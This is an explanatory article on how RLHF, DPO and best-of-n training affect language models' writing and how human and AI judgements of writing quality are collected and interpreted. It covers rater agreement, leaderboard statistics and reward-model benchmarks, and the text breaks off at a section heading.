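# Does RLHF Improve the Writing of Language Models, and How Is Writing Quality Measured Against Human Preference?

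## How preference training works and what its results are compared with

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between texts. People read a model's two responses to the same request and pick the better one. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and developers then train the language model to write texts that the reward model scores highly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used the method on summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to many kinds of requests with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how the field has since grown into a broader set of techniques for post-training, which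 is everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text.

Whether RLHF improves a model's writing depends on who judges the texts and what the texts are compared with. Understanding the comparison starts with knowing the order in which developers train a model.

### From base model to reward model

Preference training begins with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) of existing text. A base model can produce fluent prose, but its training goal is poorly suited to good writing. As Stiennon and colleagues point out, the goal doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as a poorly chosen synonym. It also pushes the model to give some probability to every text in the training data, including the bad ones.

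The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers continue next-token training on examples of the output they want, such as good summaries or helpful replies. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, pretraining gives a model knowledge, SFT gives it form and preference training gives it taste. The guide also cautions that reinforcement learning, which comes later, can only strengthen attempts the model already makes. For example, a model that never produces surprising story endings cannot be rewarded for them.

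The SFT model then writes several outputs for each prompt, and people say which they prefer. Developers ask for choices because nobody can write down a formula for good prose and because, as Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. The preferred text may still be poor, since people only compare it with the other outputs shown. Some teams save labour by collecting rankings. The InstructGPT labellers ranked four to nine outputs at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

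The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. To connect that number to human choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two texts written for the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function of the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.31 when the model assigns 73% to the chosen text and 1.31 when it assigns only 27%.

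The formula depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change its predictions. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. Adding a different amount for each prompt wouldn't change the predictions either, so a poem with a reward of 2 isn't necessarily better than an essay with a reward of 1.

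The formula also gives each text one score for all readers. Two texts can get nearly equal scores because readers can't tell them apart, or because half prefer a plain text and half prefer an ornate one. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) say that RLHF's reward starts to diverge from what people want when varied, context-dependent judgements are reduced to one number.

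### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

In the last stage, the SFT model becomes the policy, the model being trained. It writes a text for a prompt, the reward model scores the text, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring texts become more likely. Early work usually used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this step. The score covers the whole text, so it does not show which sentences earned the reward.

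Developers do not let the policy chase the score freely. They subtract a charge for moving away from the starting model. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the full reward for a text y written for a prompt x is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy produces the text, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting SFT model produces it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own texts is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. This is why the penalty is called the KL penalty.

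Stiennon and colleagues set the penalty coefficient β to 0.05 in their main runs. If a summary is 20 times as likely under the policy as under the SFT model, the penalty subtracts 0.05 times the natural logarithm of 20, or about 0.15, from its reward. A summary that is half as likely gains about 0.03. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. It also keeps the policy's texts close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most trustworthy.

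*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact formula for the policy that best satisfies this objective. That policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each text by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. With β at 0.05, if one text scores 0.15 higher than another, its odds against the other rise about 20-fold. Yet by the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.15 means that people would choose the higher-scoring text only about 54% of the time. Fully optimizing the objective therefore turns a slight preference among readers into a strong tendency in the model. Actual training runs need not reach that optimum, and developers decide how far they go.

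*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that production systems rarely run the pipeline only once, because developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models. According to Lambert, Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, went through 14 stages of data collection.

### Two alternatives: DPO and best-of-n

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. The result above gives the best policy for a given reward, and Rafailov and colleagues inverted it to find the reward that a given policy implies. That reward is β times the log ratio of the policy's probability for a text to the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when two texts answer the same prompt. Putting what remains into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that applies directly to the policy, and developers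 can minimise it on a fixed collection of preferred and rejected texts. Suppose β is 0.1, and the policy is twice as likely as the starting model to produce the preferred text and half as likely to produce the rejected one. The implied reward gap is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), or 0.14, which gives the preferred text a 53% chance of winning. Because that is still far from certain, training continues to widen the gap. The updates weight most heavily the pairs that the implied reward ranks in the wrong order. In a comparison on Reddit summaries, people preferred the DPO model's output to the PPO model's 58% of the time.

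Best-of-n leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model writes n outputs, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that its win rate against a single output from the same model cannot exceed n/(n+1). Among n+1 independent outputs, each has an equal chance of being the best, so the single output wins once in n+1 times. That allows at most 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16. These wins are based on the reward model's scores, and readers may disagree with them. Beirami and colleagues also showed that log(n) − (n−1)/n, which earlier papers had used as the KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting model, is an upper limit and that the true divergence can be much smaller. For n = 16 the limit is about 1.8. The drawback of best-of-n is the compute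 needed to generate n outputs for every request, and Rafailov and colleagues call the method impractical even for moderate n. It remains useful in experiments because it shows what a reward model selects for without the complications of a training run.

### How writing differs from tasks with a checkable answer

Developers need no reward model for a mathematics problem with a known solution or a program with a set of tests. A short piece of code compares the answer with the solution or runs the tests, and the result is the reward. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Although a check on the final answer ignores how the model got there, as Wang and colleagues note, it does settle whether the answer is right.

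Some parts of a writing request allow this kind of check. Lambert gives the example of a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A program can verify the letters, but readers have to judge whether the poem is any good, because there is no fact a program could look up to decide that.

RLHF trains a language model to produce writing that people prefer, as estimated by a reward model, and researchers usually test the result by asking people which text they prefer. A high win rate shows that readers like those in the test prefer the trained model's writing, but not whether quick choices between two texts capture what a careful reader, an editor or a novelist would mean by good writing.

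A recent approach bases the reward on a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes breaking quality down into explicit criteria, having a language model assess each one, and combining the results into a single reward. *Writer-R1* (2026) applies this to open-ended writing. An AI evaluator gives each rubric item a whole-number score, and the reward is the sum of the scores divided by the highest possible sum, so it falls between 0 and 1. If the scoring call fails, the text gets 0.4 regardless of its quality. The criteria are easier to inspect than a single learned score, but the reward still depends on a model's assessment of the text.

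### The base model, the SFT model and human text

"RLHF improves writing" can mean three different things, depending on what the RLHF model's texts compete against.

The gain over the base model is usually large but hard to interpret, because the RLHF model has also been through SFT and has learned to treat a prompt as a request, whereas a base model may simply continue the text. In the InstructGPT evaluation, labellers' preference rose in steps from plain GPT-3 to GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, then to the SFT model and then to the RLHF model. The difference between plain GPT-3 and the RLHF model therefore includes the gains from prompting and SFT. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge that prompts written for instruction-following models probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they also tested on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

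Only the comparison with the SFT model isolates preference training, and only if the rest of the set-up stays the same. In a human study by Rafailov and colleagues, people preferred the PPO model's Reddit summaries to the SFT model's 57% of the time. They also compared the PPO model's summaries at two temperatures, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Its summaries at temperature 1 beat its summaries at temperature 0 only 17% of the time. Temperature made a far bigger difference than the training method, so a comparison that doesn't hold it constant could easily mistake the effect of one for the other.

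An RLHF model also benefits from thousands of hours of human labelling that the SFT model does not receive. An SFT model trained on equally expensive examples might close part of the gap, but Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford to collect such a baseline. Rafailov and colleagues partly addressed the question by continuing ordinary supervised training on the preferred summaries alone, which did not significantly improve on the SFT model. This suggests that the contrast between preferred and rejected texts contributes some of the improvement from preference training. However, a language model wrote those summaries, and expert writing might have taught more.

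Comparisons with human text are the least stable, because the result depends on who wrote the text and why. In the Reddit data, the human summaries are the ones posters added to their own posts. For news articles, the standard human summaries come from bullet points, and Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers preferred the article's first three sentences to these summaries. Beating such texts therefore doesn't show that a model can beat a professional writer. Results for the same model also vary with the setting. With GPT-4, an OpenAI model, as the AI judge, Rafailov and colleagues' DPO model won about 61% of comparisons with the human summaries of Reddit posts, on which it had trained. It won 36% on news articles, which were new to it.

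### Why released models rarely show the effect of RLHF alone

Testing today's chatbots does not settle whether RLHF improves writing, because their training mixes several kinds of reward. Lambert estimates that human preference data costs hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. Many teams therefore use AI feedback, in which a language model makes the choices instead of people. Lambert adds that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown. Training on verifiable or rubric-graded tasks is also common. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls it a standard stage of post-training, and *What Broke & Why* notes that work on reasoning and agents often skips preference training.

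The chip maker NVIDIA documents its models in unusual detail, and they show how hard it has become to separate the stages of training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that the model went through SFT on more than 7 million examples, then reinforcement learning in 21 environments, including mathematics, code, safety and chat. For some instruction-following tasks, a predetermined rubric supplied the reward. A separate stage for software engineering came next, followed by a stage of RLHF whose reward model was a large language model trained further on human preferences. Comparing the model before and after this last stage would not isolate the effect of RLHF, because NVIDIA had already used the same reward model throughout the 21-environment stage.

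*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a similar mixture, with checkable rewards for some prompts and a reward model that compares pairs of texts for the rest. That reward model also applies a penalty for length, so a reader could not tell whether brevity in the trained model's prose came from human preferences or from the penalty.

Even SFT data may now reflect preferences. For the chat examples in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA sampled several candidate replies from GLM-5, another developer's model, and kept the one that a reward model rated highest. This uses best-of-n to make training data, so an SFT model trained on it learns some of the reward model's preferences before preference training begins.

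Training on one kind of task can also change behaviour on another. In the Nemotron 3.5 Super experiments, training on single requests with constraints raised the score on a benchmark of longer conversations by 8.3 points. Training on code or mathematics might also change a model's prose, though those experiments did not measure it. To isolate the effect of preference training, a test therefore needs to compare an SFT model whose training data no reward model has filtered with a model that differs only in the preference stage. Research teams have run such tests, but mostly on models much smaller and older than those people now use.

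## How people's preferences between texts are measured

Researchers test whether readers prefer an RLHF model's writing to an SFT model's by showing people texts from both and counting their choices. The count depends on what the models wrote about, what question the readers answered, who the readers were and how long they took, so two careful teams can test the same models and report different win rates.

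### Setting up a comparison

The prompts determine what kinds of writing a test covers. Ouyang and colleagues used requests that OpenAI's customers typed into its trial interface. They took at most 200 prompts from any one customer and put all of each customer's prompts in either the training data or the test data. In the data for their reward model, about 46% of requests asked for new text, such as a short story, 12% were open questions, and 4% asked for a summary. On a mixture like this, a model's overall win rate could rise even if its stories got worse.

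Other teams choose narrower sets. Stiennon and colleagues kept only Reddit posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, to limit the influence of length. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked models to summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions.

Raters then see the texts without the names of the systems that wrote them, because someone who knows which text came from the new model may judge it by the name instead of the prose. Raters can still recognise a model by a distinctive style. Researchers also shuffle which text appears first. If an inattentive rater always picks the text on the left, each model gets about half of that rater's votes, so the habit adds noise without favouring either model.

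Measured preferences also depend on how the question is worded. Stiennon and colleagues gave labellers a list of qualities in rough order of importance, with the essence of the post first and style last. Before seeing the post, labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. They then rated the two summaries on a 9-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was.

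Hosking and colleagues let one group of raters score each text from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important, imagining how happy they would be to receive it. A second group checked the same texts for a list of errors before giving an overall score. The second group's scores followed the listed errors more closely, because being asked about errors made raters give them more weight.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors based on a screening test. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of the people who trained it. Even so, the team describes the model as aligned with a specific group, mostly its own labellers and researchers. The labellers in such projects are not representative of readers in general. Of the 21 who answered a survey by Stiennon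 and colleagues, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and most had a university degree.

Hosking and colleagues recruited native English speakers through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants. As an attention check, they sometimes included a text that a model had written for a different prompt, and raters scored it below the other text in the pair more than 97% of the time. The raters were attentive, but they worked quickly. They earned 30 pence for scoring a pair of texts and a median of more than £13 an hour, which implies less than a minute and a half per pair. Error checking paid 60 pence, which implies that raters spent under three minutes looking for several kinds of error in two texts, though they were instructed to look up the facts.

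### Choices and ratings

A paired choice is quick, and raters don't need a shared idea of what 5 out of 7 means. But it leaves no record of why one text won. Stiennon and colleagues therefore also collected ratings from 1 to 7 on four scales:

- Coverage is how much of the post's important information the summary includes. A score of 4 means that at least one important piece is missing.
- Accuracy is whether the summary's statements match the post. Any unsupported statement, however small, limits the score to 5.
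- Coherence is how easy the summary is to understand on its own.
- Overall quality takes in all of these and anything else the labeller thinks important.

If a summary reads smoothly but invents a major detail, a rater could give it 7 for coherence and 4 for accuracy. A paired comparison would show only whether the rater preferred it to the other summary.

One weakness of ratings is that raters struggle to judge one quality at a time. In their attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed raters some texts with the wrong prompt. Raters marked more factual errors in these texts, even though a text's factual accuracy doesn't depend on its prompt and the instructions told them to judge facts in absolute terms. The team suspects that people form an overall impression early and that it influences every later answer.

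Researchers disagree about whether it is more reliable to have people compare texts or score them. Stiennon and colleagues cite work that favours comparisons. Hosking and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that raters agree most when they see several texts together but score each one separately. They showed raters two texts at a time because reading five would have tired them.

They also used ratings to estimate how much each type of error lowered a text's overall score, by comparing one group's overall scores for 900 texts with the errors another group had marked in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material lowered it much less. A model could therefore raise its overall score by refusing less often, even if it became somewhat less accurate.

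### From votes to a win rate

Suppose one model's text wins 130 of 200 comparisons, a win rate of 65%. Another 200 comparisons would give a slightly different figure, and the standard error estimates how different:

standard error = √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) ≈ 0.034

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 7 points, so the data are compatible with a true win rate from 58% to 72%, well above 50%. With a result of 54%, it would take about 600 comparisons for the interval to exclude 50%. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes.

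This calculation treats every vote as independent. If ten people judge 20 pairs each, or if many pairs share a prompt, the 200 votes carry less information than 200 independent votes would, and the true interval is wider. Researchers also have to decide how to count ties. With 100 wins, 60 losses and 40 ties, the win rate is 62.5% if they drop the ties and 60% if they count each as half a win.

Leaderboards usually convert win rates into points on a scale borrowed from Elo ratings in chess. For a win rate p,

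gap in points = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

A 65% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 108 points, with an interval from about 59 to 161. A gap of 200 points corresponds to a win rate of 76%, and 400 points to 91%. These conversions use the same Bradley–Terry formula in larger units, so only the gap between two scores is meaningful.

Points can be used to rank many models even when some pairs have never been compared. If model A beats model B 65% of the time, and B beats C 65% of the time, the gaps add up to 215 points, so A should beat C about 78% of the time. But readers could prefer A to B for its clarity, B to C for its plots and C to A for its voice, and no single set of scores would describe those choices.

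The method of fitting the scores also matters. Elo updates them after every contest, whereas Bradley–Terry fitting uses all the votes at once. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues report in *Ranking Unraveled* that Elo can rank language models inconsistently.

### How far raters agree

Stiennon and colleagues took unusual care over their labellers because of problems in an earlier project. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had also trained a summarisation model on human choices. Their labellers rated its summaries highly, but the researchers thought them fairly poor. The labellers had favoured summaries that copied sentences from the source, so the model learned to copy.

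Stiennon and colleagues first made many comparisons themselves and discussed their disagreements with a small group of labellers. They then wrote instructions for a larger group. New labellers went through paid training, where they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were too slow or disagreed too often did not continue. About 10–20% of the remaining labellers' questions came from a shared pool, so the team could compare their answers. The team also dismissed the weakest performers. Labellers could raise hard cases in a chat room, during office hours or on video calls.

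By the end, labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other on 73% (±4 points). Chance agreement would be 50%. Given these margins of error, the labellers did not reliably agree with the researchers more than the researchers agreed with each other. The 77% also doesn't show that the two groups had the same taste to begin with, because the team had trained labellers and chosen which ones to keep partly based on their agreement with the researchers. The researchers were open about this and defined a good summary as one that was good by their own judgement.

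Agreement of about 73% puts a limit on what an evaluation can detect. A simple model shows why. Suppose one text in each pair really is better, and each rater spots it with probability q, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 73% implies that q, the probability that a rater picks the better text, is about 0.84. A system that wrote the better text every time would then win only about 84% of the votes, and one that wrote the better text on 80% of prompts would win about 70%. Disagreement between raters pulls every win rate towards 50%. It also means that a reward model can predict one person's choices at most about 84% of the time.

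Pooling several raters' judgements can correct some of these disagreements. Across the training data, labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Where enough of them had judged the same pair, the majority choice of three agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one labeller. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from oversights, because pooling would not have helped if people disagreed only about pairs with nothing to choose between them. Researchers who discussed a pair agreed about 95% of the time, although some may simply have given way to a colleague. The team still usually collected one judgement per pair so that it could cover more pairs.

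Agreement also depends on how different the texts are. Among researchers, it ranged from about 65% when they compared two summaries by the same RLHF model to about 80% when they compared a human summary with one from an SFT model. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives two examples from the same data. Labellers split 11 to 11 over two readable summaries of a post about a road trip, but voted 22 to 0 against a hard-to-follow summary of another post. As models improve and their texts become harder to tell apart, evaluators should expect more close votes like the first.

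Removing the pairs people disagree about would not solve the problem. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 pairs each, chosen for different levels of agreement among annotators. The model trained on a range of agreement levels predicted people's choices best, and the one trained on the most disputed pairs did worst. The selection also changed what the scores measured. The model trained on the pairs with the most agreement gave scores that had a rank correlation of 0.75 with experts' ratings of factual consistency and 0.35 with their ratings of coherence. For the model trained on a range of agreement levels, the correlations were 0.35 for factual consistency and 0.54 for coherence.

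### Public voting on LMArena

Trained labellers are expensive, and they judge answers to other people's requests. On LMArena, which launched in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, members of the public type any prompt they like, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one or declare a tie. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes and publishes a ranking. It took the name Arena in early 2026, when it reported more than 5 million monthly users.

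Voters know what they wanted from their own prompts, and new prompts arrive constantly, which makes it hard for developers to prepare their models for the test. But nobody trains the voters or checks how carefully they read. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* notes that Arena prompts almost never recur across pairs of models. The site therefore doesn't compare all the models on the same request for a story or poem.

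Arena (2026) ranks models separately for creative writing, and on 22 November 2026 this ranking listed 425 models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,525 points, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 1,521, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon tied at 1,518. A 4-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 50.6%, a difference too small for a reader to notice. The 43-point gap between first and fifteenth place corresponds to a win rate of only 56%. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model much further down with 1,266 points, would be expected to lose to the leader about 82% of the time.

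The uncertainty in a score can be larger than these gaps. In March 2026, the leader on the creative-writing board of Arena (2026) had 1,487 points from 1,144 votes, with an interval of ±18. To show when models are too close to separate, Arena prints a "rank spread" beside each position, which gives the best and worst ranks that the intervals allow. The leader's spread ran from 1st to 8th, and the ninth-placed model's ran from 1st to 29th.

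The best-known criticism of the site is that some developers can choose which of their scores appear. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed about 2 million votes on 243 models and found that some developers had tested many private versions of a model and published only the one they liked best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. This is best-of-n applied to whole models, with voters in place of the reward model. Every score contains some luck, so the highest of many scores tends to be too high.

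To show the effect, the team entered two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. Most of the team worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the site.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. It argued that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, under rules that had been public since March 2024. It attributed the gap between the two identical models to ordinary noise, since their intervals overlapped. LMArena also rejected the gains that Singh and colleagues had simulated, because they depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ. Singh and colleagues' paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50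 points for 20 in another. LMArena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived.

LMArena is right that the 17-point gap was within the noise, but a developer who tests many versions and picks the highest score exploits that noise. The identical copies had intervals of about ±21 points. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical entries would score about 20 points too high by luck. A 20-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only about 53%, but on the creative-writing board of November 2026 it is roughly the distance between first place and fifth. The bias therefore matters mainly to people who care about the exact order at the top, and fresh votes after release should reduce it. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come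 in.

LMArena sees letting developers choose among versions that really differ as a benefit, since it helps them find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that developers will fit their models to Arena's voters and prompts instead of improving them generally. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. As LMArena pointed out, ArenaHard uses an AI to judge responses to 500 fixed prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's win rate in public votes would rise as much.

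Llama 4 is a more direct example of a model fitted to the voters. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site then added the version that Meta had released to the public. A high Arena score shows that voters like the version they saw, which may not be the one that everyone else uses. They may also like it partly for the length and formatting of its responses, for which the site has a correction called style control.

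### What confident wording hides

Voters and paid raters can only penalise mistakes they notice. Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone makes mistakes harder to see. They gave five models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language, and some texts had no added instruction. Crowd raters marked errors in 1,500 texts, and the researchers carefully checked 300 themselves. The table gives the share of texts in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

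| Instruction | Crowd raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

With no instruction about tone, the crowd reported about a fifth as many faulty texts as the researchers did. They reported about an eleventh as many for authoritative texts and more than half as many for cautious ones. So the crowd rated the authoritative texts the most accurate, although the researchers found them the least accurate.

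The researchers' percentages are based on roughly 60 texts for each instruction, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three texts. That doesn't establish that an authoritative tone makes a model less accurate. Cautious texts also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong, and the researchers were not neutral checkers because they knew the hypothesis. These problems are less likely to explain the large gap between what the researchers found in authoritative texts and what the crowd found.

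Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality were also strongly correlated across the texts (0.68). Assertiveness may have raised the quality ratings, or better answers may simply sound more assertive. If readers do reward assertiveness, preference training will make models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found some evidence of this, which they call preliminary. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. However, the two models differ in many ways besides RLHF.

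### Immediate preference, accuracy and lasting worth

An immediate preference is still worth measuring. For a birthday poem, the reader's first reaction may be most of what matters. The Interconnects newsletter essay *How RLHF works, part 2* argues that style is part of what people value in writing. It attributes Llama 3's high Arena score to the model's more entertaining personality and counts that as a real benefit to users.

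Accuracy needs a separate check by someone with the source material and enough time to use it. The accuracy scale of Stiennon and colleagues suits summaries because the post being summarised contains everything a labeller needs. For a how-to guide or an essay, checkers must find the facts elsewhere, and the results of Hosking and colleagues suggest that a few minutes of a crowd worker's time is not enough. Hosking and colleagues propose using a selected group of trained raters or combining several people's judgements more carefully.

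Lasting worth is even harder to measure. Readers may enjoy a story and forget it the next day, or find it difficult at first and appreciate it more on a second reading. They may also enjoy one story from a model but tire of the tenth because they all end the same way. Arena votes and the ratings collected by Stiennon, Hosking and their colleagues miss these effects because they record a single verdict soon after reading. To measure them, researchers could question readers again a week later or have them read many texts by the same model. They could also ask professional writers and editors, whose judgements of fiction often differ from ordinary readers'.

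## How well reward models and AI judges stand in for readers

Human readers are too slow and expensive to score every text a model writes during training, and many published evaluations of writing don't use them either. Developers and researchers instead use reward models and AI judges to predict which text a reader would choose. If those predictions are poor, the model being scored can gain points without writing any better for readers.

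### Three kinds of stand-in

A score-only reward model is the standard kind in RLHF. It scores each text separately and gives no reasons.

A prompted AI judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to compare or grade texts. Its prompt contains the writing request, the texts and often a list of criteria, and it responds with a choice ("A" or "B") or a grade. It is the easiest stand-in to set up because nobody has to collect preference data first.

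A generative reward model is a language model trained on pairs of texts that people have judged. Most versions write a critique of the two texts and then name the better one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that developers usually reward the model whenever its final choice matches the human one. With only two choices, a model that writes a worthless critique will still choose correctly about half the time. When the team trained a model without rewarding the critiques, 26% of its correct verdicts came with a critique that poorly matched the human reviewer's main arguments, as judged by GPT-5.5. Rewarding critiques for covering the points a human reviewer would raise cut that share to 17%.

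### What an accuracy figure means

Researchers test all three kinds on pairs of texts that people have already judged. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the stand-in picks the same text as the people did. Guessing gives 50%, and because readers disagree with one another, even the best possible stand-in scores below 100%.

A reward model's agreement with labelers is best judged against how often labelers agree with each other. In early summarisation work, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on Reddit summaries and tested them on summaries of news articles. The 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9%). The 1.3-billion-parameter model agreed with them 62.4% of the time.

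A reward model can agree with labelers as often as they agree with each other and still have room to improve. Under the earlier simple model of rater agreement, labelers who agree with each other 66.9% of the time would each agree with a perfect stand-in about 79% of the time. The reward model was about as reliable as one more labeler, which left it somewhat short of that 79% limit.

When people made small edits to improve a summary, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% of the time that a separate group of people preferred it. The model detected when someone had swapped the roles of the people in a summary 97.2% of the time. It did worse when an improvement made the summary shorter, scoring the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

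Accuracy also depends on how hard the pairs are. When both summaries came from models already trained with human feedback, the reward models agreed with people only 62% of the time. ROUGE, an older measure that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, fell to about 50% on such pairs. Agreement is higher in general chat. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of judges for a health application, cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that strong AI judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time. But two competent stories may lack the easily spotted differences, such as a wrong fact or an ignored instruction, that often separate two chat answers.

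### When both texts are competent

WritingPreferenceBench, first released in 2025, removes the easy differences between texts. To build it, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Correctness*) had writing instructors draft tasks in 51 categories, from cover letters to science fiction, and had 20 language models write five responses to each. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the prompt. Eleven trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of its three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too far apart. This left 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese.

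On these pairs, four score-only reward models averaged 52.7% and 14 prompted judges averaged 53.9%. The best generative reward model scored 81.8%.

The low averages make sense because the filtering removed errors that reward models can detect. A reward model can score 95% on a general benchmark by recognising unsafe, false or off-topic answers, and Ying and colleagues conclude that current reward models have mostly learned to do this. The remaining differences between the texts are in originality, style and emotional effect. Readers disagree more about these, and a single number learned from mixed chat data may hardly reflect them. The pairs are also closer in quality than typical chat pairs, which lowers accuracy for any judge, human or artificial. The experiment can't show how much each cause contributes, because it didn't test the same pairs with their errors left in.

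The 81.8% is one model's score, that of RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs only. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and two others from the RM-R1 series scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. Averaged over both languages, as the other two figures are, the three generative reward models scored about 65%. That is 12 points above the score-only models, a much smaller lead than the 29-point gap between the headline figures.

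The average for the four score-only models also has problems. One of them, AceMath-7B, was built to grade mathematics. Its English results match those of a much larger model in seven of the eight genres. This is probably a copying error, though dropping either row changes the average by less than a point. Another, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, which is far too high to be explained by guessing.

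Prompted judges also varied widely around their average. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7% in English and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7%. OpenAI's o3, set to reason at length, scored 48.1% in English and 42.0% in Chinese. On the 600 Chinese pairs, 42% is too low to be chance, so o3 tended to pick the text that the annotators had rated lower.

Ying and colleagues also stress that each model's accuracy varies widely between genres, from 18.2% to 81.8% in the most extreme cases. Both figures come from Chinese poetry, where the percentages imply only 11 pairs, with two and nine judged correctly. A model guessing at random would score that low or that high about once in 15 tries, and the study tested 21 models, so these extremes are weak evidence about whether models can judge poetry.

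The preferred and rejected texts are also only loosely matched in length. Among the English texts, the standard deviation of length was about three times as large for the preferred texts as for the rejected ones. A judge strongly biased toward long or short text could gain or lose accuracy on some pairs because of length alone.

### Whether reasoning helps

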